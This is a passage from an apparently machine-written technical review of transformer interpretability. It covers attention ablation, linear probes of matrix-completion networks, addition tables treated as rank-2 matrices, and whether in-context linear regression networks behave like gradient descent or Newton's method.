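In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) review this debate and the experiments that followed, and they reject both extremes. They conclude that attention patterns are useful for generating hypotheses, but that researchers need to intervene on the heads to find out which ones matter. In the pruning studies they describe, some heads with clear patterns were dispensable and some with obscure patterns were critical.

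Interventions have limits too. Removing a head may have little effect if another head already does the same job or takes over once the first is gone. An intervention can also cause a failure by creating unfamiliar hidden states, as with the uniform ablation of BERT. Kadem and Zheng add that ablation mainly tests whether a component is necessary, not whether it is a complete explanation. Wen and colleagues point out that the result can also depend on whether the remaining heads can adapt. Readable heads often look unimportant when researchers disable one head in a fixed network, but they tend to remain when the network retrains with fewer heads.

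An attention pattern can suggest a hypothesis, and an intervention can show that a component matters, but neither identifies the algorithm.

Forcing uniform attention destroyed completion in the matrix completion network, so that network relies on its learned patterns, but another network might complete matrices without them. As in the bracket network with counters, the first layer's MLP could write each visible entry into a slot reserved for its position. Uniform attention in the second layer would then add up the slots and give every position a copy of the whole visible matrix, from which an MLP with enough capacity could calculate the missing entry by any method. Training a network with uniform attention from the start would show whether it can learn such a solution, which ablating a trained network cannot show.

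## Reading row and column factors from hidden states

Hidden states may offer more direct evidence of the completion method than attention patterns, which don't identify it on their own. Alternating minimization and gradient descent both predict an entry as u_i · v_j, the dot product of its row and column factors. A network that uses such a method should hold these factors somewhere in its hidden states, while one that applies a formula like x = c A⁻¹ b directly to the visible entries can predict the entry without them.

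### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio introduced the standard tool for this search in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The experimenter runs a trained network on many inputs and records the hidden state h at some layer. A linear probe is a weight matrix W and a constant b, fitted so that

ŷ = W h + b

comes as close as possible to a chosen quantity y. The network itself doesn't change. If the probe also predicts y well on examples left out of the fitting, a weighted sum of the hidden state is enough to recover y.

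Researchers keep probes simple because a large enough probe, given the visible entries, could complete the matrix even if the network had not. However, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that information can be present without being linearly decodable, so a failed linear probe is weak evidence that the factors are absent.

### Three probes of the BERT network

Gopalani and colleagues probed a 12-layer version of their network for 7 × 7 matrices of rank 2 because they expected clearer differences between layers than in a four-layer version.

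They first probed the hidden state at each position for the visible entries of its own row, with zeros in place of the missing entries. The probes did much better after layers 3 and 4 than after any other layer. This fits the row heads in the smaller network. But almost any completion method needs the visible row, so the result doesn't favor one method over another.

The second target was the true value of a masked entry. Before any attention, a probe at a masked position can do no better than guess a value near zero. The probe's error fell with depth at an uneven rate, which Gopalani and colleagues take as a hint that the network may be running some optimization layer by layer.

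Alain and Bengio saw a similar improvement with depth in their networks. They attributed it entirely to training, which requires the last layer to make the answer linearly readable. Gradual improvement is not inevitable, though. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) probed TabPFN, a transformer that predicts one column of a table from the others. On simple formulas, the probe could read the answer well by layer 5 and improved little after that. BERT's steady improvement is therefore slight evidence of step-by-step refinement. A stronger test would compare the probe's error after each layer with a particular solver's error after each round.

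The third target was the first left singular vector of the complete matrix, seven numbers, one per row, that describe how the strongest component of the matrix varies from row to row. The average absolute cosine similarity between the predicted and true vectors was not much above 0.3, about what two random vectors of seven numbers would give. Gopalani and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

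Even a network that factorizes the matrix could fail this test. Singular vectors have no definite sign, since negating a left singular vector and the matching right one leaves the matrix unchanged. If the software picks the sign more or less arbitrarily, the probe's best prediction under squared error is close to zero. Gopalani and colleagues ignored the sign when they scored the predictions, but they don't mention making it consistent before fitting the probe.

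The probe also had to recover all seven numbers from the hidden state at every position. In alternating minimization, the positions in row i need only that row's factors, so a network could use this method without storing all seven numbers at any one position.

### Summary tokens in MatrixFormer

Saha and colleagues looked for factors in MatrixFormer, their completion network with about 78 million parameters, and found them much more clearly. MatrixFormer represents each matrix entry by 768 numbers. The alternating row and column attention in its eight blocks is built in, not learned. Each row and each column also has its own 12 extra tokens, which collect information about that row or column as a whole. Saha and colleagues say row and column factors inspired these summary tokens. For each missing entry, the network outputs a probability distribution, whose mean is its prediction.

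All training matrices were synthetic. The main families had ranks from 1 to 160, and the sizes eventually reached 2,000 × 1,000. The share of hidden entries was usually between 5% and 75%, and in some matrices it depended on the hidden values. Without further training, MatrixFormer had the lowest overall error of nine methods on two collections of real tables. On film ratings, it was about as good as the best specialized method.

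For the probing experiment, Saha and colleagues generated matrices X = UVᵀ with normally distributed factors and left 40% of the entries visible. They used three ratios of rank to size, with three sizes per ratio and ten matrices per size. At a ratio of 1/64, for example, the sizes were 128, 256 and 512, with ranks 2, 4 and 8.

They then fitted a separate probe for each matrix using ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Each probe predicted a row's factors u_i from that row's 12 summary tokens, joined into one list of 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers. They fitted each probe on seven eighths of the rows and scored it on the remaining eighth, repeating this eight times so that every row was held out once. The score, R², is the share of the factors' variance that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

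Before the first block, R² is zero because every row has the same summary tokens. After the eighth block, it is 0.99 at a ratio of 1/64, 0.97 at 1/32 and 0.86 at 1/16. The column tokens give almost the same scores for the column factors.

At each ratio, the balance between free parameters and visible entries is the same for all matrix sizes, so this sweep avoids the usual problem that larger matrices are easier. At a ratio of 1/16, R² still falls from 0.93 for 64 × 64 matrices of rank 4 to 0.73 for 256 × 256 matrices of rank 16. The overall average of 0.86 implies about 0.92 for the middle size, so most of the drop is between the middle and largest sizes. A shortage of visible entries can't explain this drop. Either the summary tokens represent 16 factors less well than 4, or the probe extracts them less accurately.

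### How much the visible row already reveals

A score of 0.99 sounds like proof that the network has factorized the matrix, but the visible entries alone would give a high score too. If V is the matrix of column factors, the complete row i is V u_i, a linear function of the row's factors. Hiding 60% of the entries and putting zeros in their place gives 0.4 V u_i on average, plus noise that depends on which entries are hidden. For these matrices, the best linear map from the zero-filled row back to u_i has

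R² ≈ 1 / (1 + 1.5 r/n),

where 1.5 is the ratio of hidden to visible entries.

| Rank / size | Free parameters per visible entry | R² from summary tokens | R² from the zero-filled row (calculated) | Rows for fitting, per factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 56 |
| 1/32 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 28 |
| 1/16 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 14 |

The calculated values are an upper limit on how well a probe on the zero-filled row could score, because a real probe would have to learn the map from a limited number of rows. Even so, a network that only copied the visible row into its summary tokens could score almost as well as MatrixFormer at the two lower ratios, and perhaps better at 1/16.

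An exact factorization would score close to 1 at all three ratios, because the matrices contain no noise and a typical row has at least six visible entries per factor. At 1/64, the summary tokens leave about 1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 2.3% for the zero-filled row. This small difference, rather than the score of 0.99, is the evidence for factorization. It suggests that the network corrects for some of the noise from the mask, as a row update in alternating minimization would. Running the same probe on the zero-filled rows would measure the difference properly, but Saha and colleagues don't report this baseline.

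The probe also has fewer rows per factor to learn from at higher ratios (last column of the table), so part of the decline from 0.99 to 0.86 may come from the probe instead of the network.

The BERT and MatrixFormer results are therefore more similar than they look. A similar calculation shows that a network storing the visible row of a 7 × 7 matrix of rank 2 would give an R² of nearly 0.9 for the row factors, if there were enough rows to fit a probe for each matrix. BERT stores something close to that row in layers 3 and 4.

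### Planted row groups

Saha and colleagues also tested whether MatrixFormer's hidden states reveal groups of similar rows. They made a single 64 × 64 matrix with four groups of 16 rows. Each group had its own random profile, and each row was its group's profile plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. They shuffled the rows, hid 60% of the entries and averaged the hidden states of all entries in each row. They then applied a standard clustering method to these averages to group the rows, specifying only the number of groups.

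Agreement, measured by the adjusted Rand index (1 for a perfect match, about 0 for chance), rose from −0.014 before attention to 1.000 after the eighth block.

This problem is easy because comparing rows directly would be enough to tell whether most pairs belong to the same group. Two rows share about ten visible entries, where the average squared difference is about 0.125 for rows of the same group and 2.125 for rows of different groups. The result therefore shows that the network brings similar rows together, which many completion methods would do.

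### One probe for all matrices or one for each

Another difference is that Gopalani and colleagues used one probe for all matrices, while Saha and colleagues fitted a new one to each. This matters because many pairs of factors give the same matrix, and a network may hold a different version of them for each matrix it completes. Only a probe fitted to a single matrix can learn to convert the network's version into the version the probe is meant to predict.

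This can happen even with a quantity that has only one correct value, as in TabPFN. Gupta and colleagues probed it for the coefficients α and β of a linear formula. The probe failed even on its own training data when they pooled hidden states from many separate datasets, but succeeded when they combined the datasets into one table with an extra column indicating which coefficients applied. They caution that the successful probe may have been identifying which dataset a row came from instead of reading the coefficients.

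A shared linear probe can recover some other quantities. Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, gave seven networks, including TabPFN, points from sine waves and probed for the frequency. One linear probe per network recovered it across all the waves, with an R² of at least 0.95. But a shared probe's failure to recover singular vectors from BERT doesn't show that BERT has no factors.

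Fitting a separate probe to each of BERT's matrices isn't practical, because holding out one row would leave only six to fit a map from hundreds of numbers. A shared probe would be better, with a target that doesn't depend on the choice of factors. In a rank-2 matrix, every row is a linear combination of rows 1 and 2, with unique coefficients, unless those two rows are parallel. The probe could be trained to predict row 5's coefficients, for example, from the hidden states at that row's positions. Success would be good evidence for a row factor, but failure could still mean that the network uses a different pair of rows as its basis.

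The training data may also matter. BERT was trained only on rank-2 matrices of one size, so a procedure specific to rank 2 was enough. MatrixFormer was trained on many ranks and sizes, and its architecture includes a place to summarize each row. Training MatrixFormer's architecture on a single rank, or a BERT on many, would help separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture.

### Checks on the probe

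MatrixFormer's probe has 9,216 inputs but only 56 to 448 rows to learn from, so it could fit almost any targets on those rows. Saha and colleagues guard against this by scoring the probe on held-out rows. They also set aside a ninth of the rows before choosing any of the probe's settings, and the scores hardly changed.

They also shuffled the factors among the rows before fitting, and R² fell to between −0.03 and −0.01. They conclude that the width of the input doesn't explain the high scores, which is true, but the scores on held-out rows had already shown this. After shuffling, a held-out row's target is unrelated to its tokens, so no probe could predict it. The check could have exposed a leak between the fitting and scoring rows, but it gives little evidence of how much the probe itself contributes to the scores.

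Hewitt and Liang proposed a more demanding control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word type a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a flexible probe could succeed by memorizing the labels. The gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task indicates how much of the score depends on the representation. MatrixFormer's rows never repeat, so this control doesn't carry over directly.

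An untrained network would be a more useful comparison. Sharma and colleagues made that comparison for a network they had trained themselves. The linear probe's R² for frequency was 0.998 after training and 0.18 with random weights. A more powerful probe reached at least 0.99 even with random weights, so the information was present before training, and training made it linearly readable. Saha and colleagues report no such comparison for MatrixFormer.

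### Whether the network uses the factors

Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the information a probe had found and measured the effect on the network's behavior. They found that a probe's accuracy didn't reliably predict the size of that effect.

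Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer trained to count objects. Probes could read the count from a summary token in the middle layers with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that token with one from an image with a different count changed the answer only when done in the final layers. Patching the tokens for individual objects in the middle layers did change the answer, even though probes could barely read the count from them.

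MatrixFormer discards its summary tokens after the eighth block and computes its predictions only from the tokens for individual entries. The summary tokens can therefore affect predictions only through their earlier states, but the reported scores of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.86 come from their final states, after the eighth block.

Saha and colleagues report no interventions on those earlier states. Sharma and colleagues ran such an intervention in their study of frequency. In a small network trained on data from decision trees, they picked the 16 of 192 directions in the hidden state that correlated most strongly with frequency and replaced the values along them with values from another input. This moved the prediction 68% of the way to the other input's prediction, compared with 6% for 16 random directions.

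For MatrixFormer, the equivalent would be to find the directions that carry the row factors and swap them between rows i and k before the last block. If the network predicts entries from the factors in its summary tokens, its predictions for row i should move toward u_k · v_j. A weak effect would be harder to interpret, because the tokens for missing entries can also use the visible entries in their row directly.

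A strong effect would show that the network predicts from row factors, but not which factorization method it uses to find them.

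## Addition tables as rank-2 matrices

Matrix completion can also describe how a network learns, even when no matrix appears in its input. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2024) trained small GPTs to add and compared learning addition to filling in a table of sums, with i + j in row i and column j. A training example such as 12 + 35 = 47 shows the network one entry, and the sums left out of training are the masked entries.

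The main network, NanoGPT, has six layers of six attention heads and about 10.6 million parameters. It reads and writes one character at a time, so 128 is entered as 1, 2 and 8. In the plain format, an example looks like 128+367=495. The reverse format puts the last digit of the answer first, giving 128+367=594. Lee and colleagues trained separate networks on different numbers of sums and tested them on other sums. On three-digit addition, accuracy in the reverse format jumped from near zero to near 100% between 1,000 and 4,000 training sums. Networks trained on the plain format never reached 100%. The researchers wanted to know why the ability to add appears so suddenly as the training set grows.

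### Recovering a sum from three others

Row i of the table is (i + 1, i + 2, …, i + n), which is i times the row (1, 1, …, 1) plus the row (1, 2, …, n). Every row is therefore a linear combination of the same two rows, and the table has rank 2.

Take rows 2 and 4 and columns 3 and 7. The visible entries are 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 7 = 9 and 4 + 3 = 7, and 4 + 7 is missing. Column 3 shows that moving from row 2 to row 4 adds 2, so the missing entry is 9 + 2 = 11. In general, with a, b and c visible,

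x = b + c − a.

This is the rank-1 formula bc/a with addition and subtraction in place of multiplication and division. The formulas correspond because e^(i+j) = e^i × e^j, so replacing each sum in the addition table with its exponential gives a rank-1 table. The path rule for rank 1 therefore applies here too, and recovering a missing entry requires a path of visible entries from its row to its column.

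The formula uses more than the rank. As *The Algebraic Combinatorial Approach for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* explains, rank 2 means that every 3 × 3 block has determinant zero, which places no restriction on a 2 × 2 block. Someone who knew only that the table had rank 2 could complete the 2 × 2 block containing 5, 9 and 7 with any number. They would usually need the other eight entries of a 3 × 3 block to work out the ninth.

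### Where the jump should come

If a network learns addition by completing the table, its accuracy should jump once the training sums contain enough information to complete it. An n × n matrix of rank 2 has 4n − 4 free parameters, so the number of sums needed grows at least in proportion to n. If the sums are chosen at random, the number needed grows slightly faster, roughly as n log n.

For two-digit addition, n is 100 and the addition table has 10,000 entries. The next table gives estimates for random training sets. Its last column gives an upper limit on how often a method that uses only the rank and the visible entries could complete the whole addition table, since such a method needs at least two visible entries in every row and column.

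| Training sums | Missing sums that b + c − a can recover | Chance that it recovers the whole table | Chance of two visible entries in every row and column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| 300 | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| 500 | 99% | 30% | under 1% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 99% | 94% |
| 1,500 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The number of examples needed to complete the table depends on what the method is given and how success is scored. A method given the additive rule would get most sums right after 200 examples, while one given only the rank would rarely complete the table with fewer than about 700.

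### Two jumps near 1,500 sums

Lee and colleagues ran a completion algorithm on tables with n = 20, 50, 100 and 500 and report that its success rate jumps when the number of visible entries is roughly proportional to n. For this comparison, they trained the network only at n = 100, on randomly chosen two-digit sums. The network and the algorithm both became almost perfect at about 1,500 sums, or 15% of the table.

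The match is less informative than it looks, partly because the algorithm uses a rule for rank-1 matrices, while addition tables have rank 2. According to the 2023 version of the paper, Lee and colleagues looked for 2 × 2 blocks with three visible entries and chose the fourth to make the determinant zero. From 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and 2 + 1 = 3, this rule gives 3 × 3 ÷ 2 = 4.5 for 2 + 2. No 2 × 2 block of an addition table has determinant zero. The printed algorithm returns "Success" once it has filled every entry, without checking the values, so its success rate measures only whether the table can be filled.

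This could still be a useful measure, because the additive rule can fill the same entries as the rank-1 rule. But then the jump should come earlier. If the algorithm can use any two rows and columns, as the paper's description suggests, it should fill the whole table about half the time with 550 sums and 99% of the time with 950.

The printed pseudocode uses only adjacent rows and columns, which would delay the jump. But this version shouldn't scale with n as reported. A filled 2 × 2 block can grow only if at least one of the eight entries along its sides is visible, so its chance of growing depends on the share of the table that is visible. With 15 visible entries per row, that share falls from 15% at n = 100 to 3% at n = 500, and the chance that the block can grow falls from 73% to 22%.

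These problems don't affect the network's jump at 1,500 sums, which was measured separately. For anyone who knows the additive rule, a training set of 500 sums already determines about 99% of the table, but the network needed about three times as many. A lack of information could explain that difference only if the network also had to discover the rule.

### Larger tables

Testing whether the network's jump moves with n, as completion predicts, requires more than one table size. To compare formats, Lee and colleagues repeated the training with longer numbers, and the reverse format needed about the same number of examples for 5, 7 and 10 digits. Over that range, n grows from 100,000 to 10 billion, so completion would need at least 100,000 times as many sums. A 10-digit table of rank 2 has about 40 billion free parameters, but the largest training sets in this comparison had about 200,000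 sums.

No completion method could learn 10-digit addition from so few entries, but a method that works on digits could, because each digit of the answer depends only on two digits and a carry. In the reverse format, the network writes the answer in the order the carries arise. In the plain format, it must write the leading digit first, even though that digit can depend on every digit of both numbers. The number of examples it needed in the plain format grew with the length of the numbers.

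The effect of format is evidence against pure completion. The plain and reverse versions of an example reveal the same entry of the table, so a completion method would learn equally fast from both. Examples that wrote out every intermediate step reduced the number of sums needed to learn three-digit addition to 1,000. This is fewer than the 1,999 independent numbers that define a three-digit addition table when its row and column values are unknown, but these examples also show the network how to add digit by digit.

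The attention layers matter as well. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) uses three-digit addition to test an attention mask that restricts which positions attention can draw on. Trained on about 4,000 sums, 0.4% of the total, the network with this mask was more accurate than the others, which failed to generalize. Yet the rule b + c − a can recover about 96% of the table from 4,000 random sums. The paper does not compare its networks with matrix completion, but its result shows that the location of the jump depends on the network as well as on the visible entries.

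### Numbers left out of training

A more direct test is to remove some numbers from training altogether. If 437 never appears, row 437 and column 437 are empty. Neither the rank nor the additive rule determines their entries, because no training example shows how row 437 differs from the other rows. A network that treats numbers as unrelated labels would have to guess them.

Lee and colleagues removed 100, 200 or 500 randomly chosen numbers from the training data for three-digit addition. They then measured accuracy on 10,000 random sums and, separately, on sums with at least one of the missing numbers.

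| Numbers removed | Share of table in an empty row or column | Plain, all sums | Plain, sums with a missing number | Reverse, all sums | Reverse, sums with a missing number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 92.7% | – | 99.9% | – |
| 100 | 19% | 93.4% | 94.4% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 200 | 36% | 93.6% | 95.3% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 500 | 75% | 93.5% | 94.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Accuracy didn't fall even with three quarters of the table impossible to complete. Lee and colleagues suggest that removing numbers might help slightly by acting as regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. But the plain results varied by two to three percentage points between runs, so the apparent gains of less than one point may be noise.

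These networks therefore use something other than a sum's position in the addition table, probably the digits. A network that has never seen 437 has still seen other numbers with a 4, a 3 and a 7 in the same places. Two further experiments in the 2023 version of the paper support this. In one, Lee and colleagues removed every number with a 5 in a particular position. In the other, they removed all examples with two-digit numbers, leaving 7,655 sums of one-digit and three-digit numbers. The table compares the results for the reverse format.

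| Numbers removed | Empty rows | Accuracy on sums with a missing number |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 100 | 99.9% |
| All with 5 in the tens place | 100 | 94.2% |
| All with 5 in the hundreds place | 100 | 85.5% |
| All with 5 in the ones place | 100 | 66% |
| All two-digit numbers | 90 | Network fails; no figure stated |

These cases are almost the same for the addition table, since each empties 90 or 100 rows and as many columns, but they are very different for the network. Removing numbers at random still leaves plenty of examples of every digit in every place. Without any 5s in the ones place, the network has to transfer what it learned about 5 from the other places, and it only sometimes succeeds. Lee and colleagues suggest that the ones place matters most because it never receives a carry, which makes it the easiest place to learn digit addition that also applies elsewhere.

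The failure on two-digit numbers resembles BERT's failure on matrices with fewer columns. Like BERT, NanoGPT uses a separate embedding for each position in the sequence. If both numbers in every training example have one or three digits, the plus sign never appears in the position it has in 37+45. Lee and colleagues also found that networks trained on numbers with up to seven digits could not add eight-digit numbers. They write on their conference poster that the network learns an accurate mapping for the lengths it has seen but "clearly not the 'actual' algorithm of addition".

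The test with missing numbers therefore rules out completion of the table of whole numbers as a full account of what these networks learned, but they could still be completing a smaller table. The addition table for single digits has only ten rows and ten columns, and a network could fill in some of its entries from others. This is probably unnecessary when training on thousands of three-digit sums, because they contain nearly every pair of digits in every place. The 66% result shows that the network can also add pairs of digits it hasn't seen in a given place, since removing 5 from the ones place empties a row and a column of the digit table for that place, and guessing the last digit would be right only about 10% of the time.

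The test also used three-digit addition, whereas the two jumps near 1,500 were for two-digit addition. A network trained on few two-digit sums could use patterns in the table that a network with more data no longer uses. Giving each number from 0 to 99 its own random symbol would remove the digits but keep the table and its rank the same, which would show how much the digits contribute to the jump. If the jump stayed near 1,500, completion would become a better explanation for it.

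### Jumps over data and jumps over training time

The jump in addition and the drop in BERT's loss look alike on a graph, but their horizontal axes differ. Each point on the addition graph is a separate network, plotted against the number of sums in its training set. The BERT graph shows a single network's loss against the number of training steps completed, with new matrices at every step.

A shortage of visible entries could explain a jump that occurs as the amount of training data increases. There is only one addition table, and if the training sums don't determine the rest of it, further training on the same sums adds no information. A shortage can't explain BERT's drop near step 15,000, because each of BERT's inputs is a separate completion problem, and most of them already had a unique answer at step 1. The drop came from a change in the network's ability to find those answers.

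Completion would also happen at a different stage. BERT completes a matrix it has never seen in a single pass through its layers, with fixed weights. The addition network receives only two numbers at a time, so its input contains no table to complete. If it completes one at all, it does so during training, which adjusts its weights to fit the visible sums, much as gradient descent adjusts two factors to fit the visible entries of one matrix. Gopalani and colleagues cite the addition paper as showing that learning addition from samples is equivalent to low-rank matrix completion. Even if that were fully correct, it would describe what training does with a dataset and give no reason to expect a completion algorithm in a trained network's attention heads.

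An experimenter could separate the two effects by varying the amount of data and the length of training. If addition networks trained ten times longer still jumped at 1,500 sums, short training would not be the cause. If the jump moved to 600 sums, the original networks had enough information but were not trained long enough. A similar experiment for BERT would vary the number of matrices in a fixed training set, to show how many the network needs to learn a completion method that works on new matrices.

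## In-context linear regression: telling solvers apart by dimension and conditioning

In-context linear regression, like BERT's completion task, gives a network a new problem in every pass through its layers. The prompt lists examples (x, y) that follow one linear rule, y = w · x, and ends with a new x without its y. Each x is a list of d numbers, and the d weights in w change with every prompt. The network has to work out the rule from the examples and predict the missing y. The task is useful for identifying which algorithm a network has learned because it has many textbook solvers whose speeds and failures are well understood.

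### A matrix with one missing corner

If you write each example as a column, with y underneath x, a prompt with k examples and a query becomes a matrix with d + 1 rows and k + 1 columns, missing only the query's y in the bottom right corner. The bottom row is a linear combination of the rows above it, with coefficients w, so the matrix has rank at most d. Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, write the prompt in this form, with a zero in the missing corner.

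For d = 1, take the example x = 2, y = 6 and the new input 5. The matrix has rows (2, 5) and (6, ?), and the missing entry is 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15. For larger d, the completion formula for rank r applies with d in place of r:

y = c A⁻¹ b,

where c holds the y values of d examples, A holds their inputs and b is the new input. The product c A⁻¹ is the rule w. With fewer than d examples, the matrix has at most d columns, so any value in the corner gives rank d or less, and the answer isn't unique.

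The regression task is easier than BERT's in one way, because the missing entry is always in the same place, and it is also easier to evaluate. If the weights w come from a normal distribution centered on zero and the examples have no noise, the posterior mean is the minimum-norm least squares prediction, which uses the smallest w that fits every example. Researchers can therefore compare a network with the best possible predictor, which nobody reported doing for BERT.

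### Error against the number of examples

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a GPT-style transformer with 12 layers and eight heads per layer on linear rules with d = 20. They trained it for 500,000 steps, each on 64 new prompts. They scaled the squared error so that always guessing zero gives an error of 1. With 20 examples, least squares has no error, and the network's error was 0.02. With 40 examples, the network's error fell to 0.0006. Memorization can't explain this, because even the best of the 32 million rules in the training data would give an error of about 0.2.

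They also varied the rank, in effect, by drawing the inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace, which lowers the prompt matrix's rank from 20 to 10. The network's error was 0.036 after only 10 examples, whereas no method can get below 0.5 on ordinary prompts with so few. As in BERT's rank-1 test, inverting a block of the original size would fail. But least squares, gradient descent and many other solvers adapt to the lower rank automatically, so the result can't distinguish between them.

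A more specific test adds noise to the y values. The error of ordinary least squares then peaks when the number of examples is close to d, because it fits the noise exactly. The network, trained only on noiseless prompts, had a similar peak. Because this mistake is avoidable, sharing it is stronger evidence that the two methods are related than shared accuracy would be.

Garg and colleagues then trained networks of several sizes at dimensions d from 10 to 50. The error after 2d examples rose with the dimension and fell with network size. At d = 50, the loss barely moved in 500,000 steps unless training began with 5-dimensional inputs and added dimensions gradually. Without this gradual increase, the loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly. The plateau seemed to last longer at higher dimensions, much as BERT's drop came later at higher ranks. Because this experiment varied the dimension used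 in training, it doesn't identify the solver.

### Comparing predictions instead of errors

Since equal errors don't show that two methods are the same, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared predictions directly. Their main measure is the average of

(network's prediction − solver's prediction)²

over random prompts and new inputs. They also gave the network many new inputs after the same examples, fitted a linear rule to its answers, and compared the fitted weights with the solver's.

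For d = 8, a 16-layer network's predictions agreed better with least squares than with nearest neighbors, a single step of gradient descent, one pass of gradient descent through the examples, or ridge regression. The squared difference from least squares, scaled for dimension, was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. Prompts with fewer than eight examples are the informative ones, because many rules then fit exactly and the solvers return different ones. With so few examples, the network's predictions were close to those of the minimum-norm rule.

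When the y values are noisy, the posterior mean is the ridge regression solution with a penalty equal to the noise variance divided by the variance of the weights. Akyürek and colleagues varied both variances, and in every case the penalty that best matched the network was this optimal ratio. This is good evidence that a large enough network approximates the posterior mean, but any accurate solver for that ridge problem would give the same predictions.

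The algorithm that the networks matched best changed with depth. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. Akyürek and colleagues call these algorithmic phases, but one iterative method could produce all of them. Gradient descent that starts from zero and stops early leaves its weights too small in directions where the inputs hardly vary. A ridge penalty shrinks the same weights, so stopping early can look like ridge regression, while running to convergence gives the least-squares solution.

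The networks needed a width of at least 16 numbers per hidden state for d = 8, and 32 for d = 16, to come close to ridge-like solutions. A standard method for computing the exact solution one example at a time stores a d × d matrix, which has 64 entries for d = 8 and 256 for d = 16. That matrix is too big for the hidden state at one position, so networks this narrow probably didn't use this method in its simplest form.

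Akyürek and colleagues also probed a network trained on 4-dimensional problems. The sum of y times x over the examples became readable around layer 7, and the least squares weights around layer 12. Gradient descent and exact least squares both compute this sum before the weights, so the order is consistent with either method.

### Gradient descent in a single layer

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, compared weights as well as outputs. They used linear attention, which omits the softmax step that makes ordinary attention weights positive and sum to one. In this simpler network, one layer can carry out exactly one step of gradient descent. Starting from w = 0, a step of size η on N examples gives

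w = (η/N) Σ y_i x_i,

so the prediction for a new input x is

(η/N) Σ y_i (x_i · x).

A linear attention head computes this if it weights each example's y value by the dot product of that example's input and the new input.

To test whether training finds this solution, the researchers trained a one-layer network with d = 10 and 10 examples per prompt. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best step size. After a correction for scale, its weights also matched the theoretical ones, and a network with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss. When the researchers changed the range of the inputs, the network's error grew just as gradient descent's did. When they applied the layer repeatedly, with both methods slowed down by the same factor, the two losses fell together.

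The evidence that this network performs gradient descent is hard to dispute, but a single linear attention layer can do little else, and one step of gradient descent solves the regression poorly. It is harder to determine what deeper networks do.

### Why the condition number matters

The relevant matrix is S = Σ x_i x_iᵀ, which measures how much the example inputs vary in each direction. Its condition number is large when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Gradient descent then converges slowly, because a step small enough to be stable in the high-variation directions makes little progress in the low-variation ones.

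Suppose S has only two directions, with strengths 100 and 1, so its condition number is 100. Each gradient step multiplies the error in a direction of strength s by 1 − ηs. With η = 1/100, the first step removes all the error in the strong direction, but the error in the weak direction shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 459 steps to fall to a hundredth of its initial value. The best possible step size roughly halves this number. If a network performed one step per layer with η = 1/100, 12 layers would leave 89% of the error in the weak direction.

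Newton's method for inverting a matrix starts with a rough estimate M of the inverse of S and repeatedly replaces it with

2M − M S M.

In a single direction, M is a number m, and the error is 1 − sm. After one update, the error is

1 − s(2m − sm²) = (1 − sm)²,

so every iteration squares it. A common starting point is S divided by the square of its largest strength. In the weak direction, this gives m = 0.0001 and an error of 0.9999. Squaring makes little difference at first, but after 16 iterations the error is below a hundredth.

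| Condition number | Gradient steps | Newton iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 | 9 |
| 100 | 459 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 4,603 | 23 |

The number of gradient steps needed to solve the regression grows in proportion to the condition number, while the number of Newton iterations needed grows with its logarithm. A network with a fixed number of layers should therefore fail on badly conditioned prompts if each layer does a few gradient steps, and succeed if each does a few Newton iterations.

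The condition number is a cleaner variable than rank or size. With noiseless data and at least d independent examples, the prompt has exactly one answer whatever the condition number, so a failure can't come from missing information. In matrix completion, increasing the rank makes the computation harder and also leaves more masks without a unique answer.

The number of examples affects conditioning too. Even when the inputs vary equally in all 20 dimensions on average, S has a condition number of roughly 30 with 40 random examples and typically several thousand with 20. This may explain why the network that Garg and colleagues trained had an error of 0.02 with 20 examples, which already determine a unique answer, but only 0.0006 with 40.

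The deeper networks in the study by von Oswald and colleagues had already learned to improve the conditioning. With two or five layers, they beat the same number of plain gradient steps. Their behavior matched a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step, replacing x with (I − γ X Xᵀ)x, where X is the matrix of example inputs and γ is a tuned number. This changes a direction's strength from s to s(1 − γs)². With γ = 0.5, strengths of 1 and 0.1 become 0.25 and about 0.09, so the condition number falls from 10 to less than 3. The five-layer network's predictions matched those of GD++ nearly perfectly, but the averaging test on the weights no longer worked.

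### Matching layers to Newton iterations

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, tested these predictions on a standard softmax transformer. They used the same setup as Garg and colleagues, with 12 layers, 20 dimensions and up to 40 examples. To see how far the calculation had progressed at each layer, they froze the network and trained a new output layer on that layer's hidden states.

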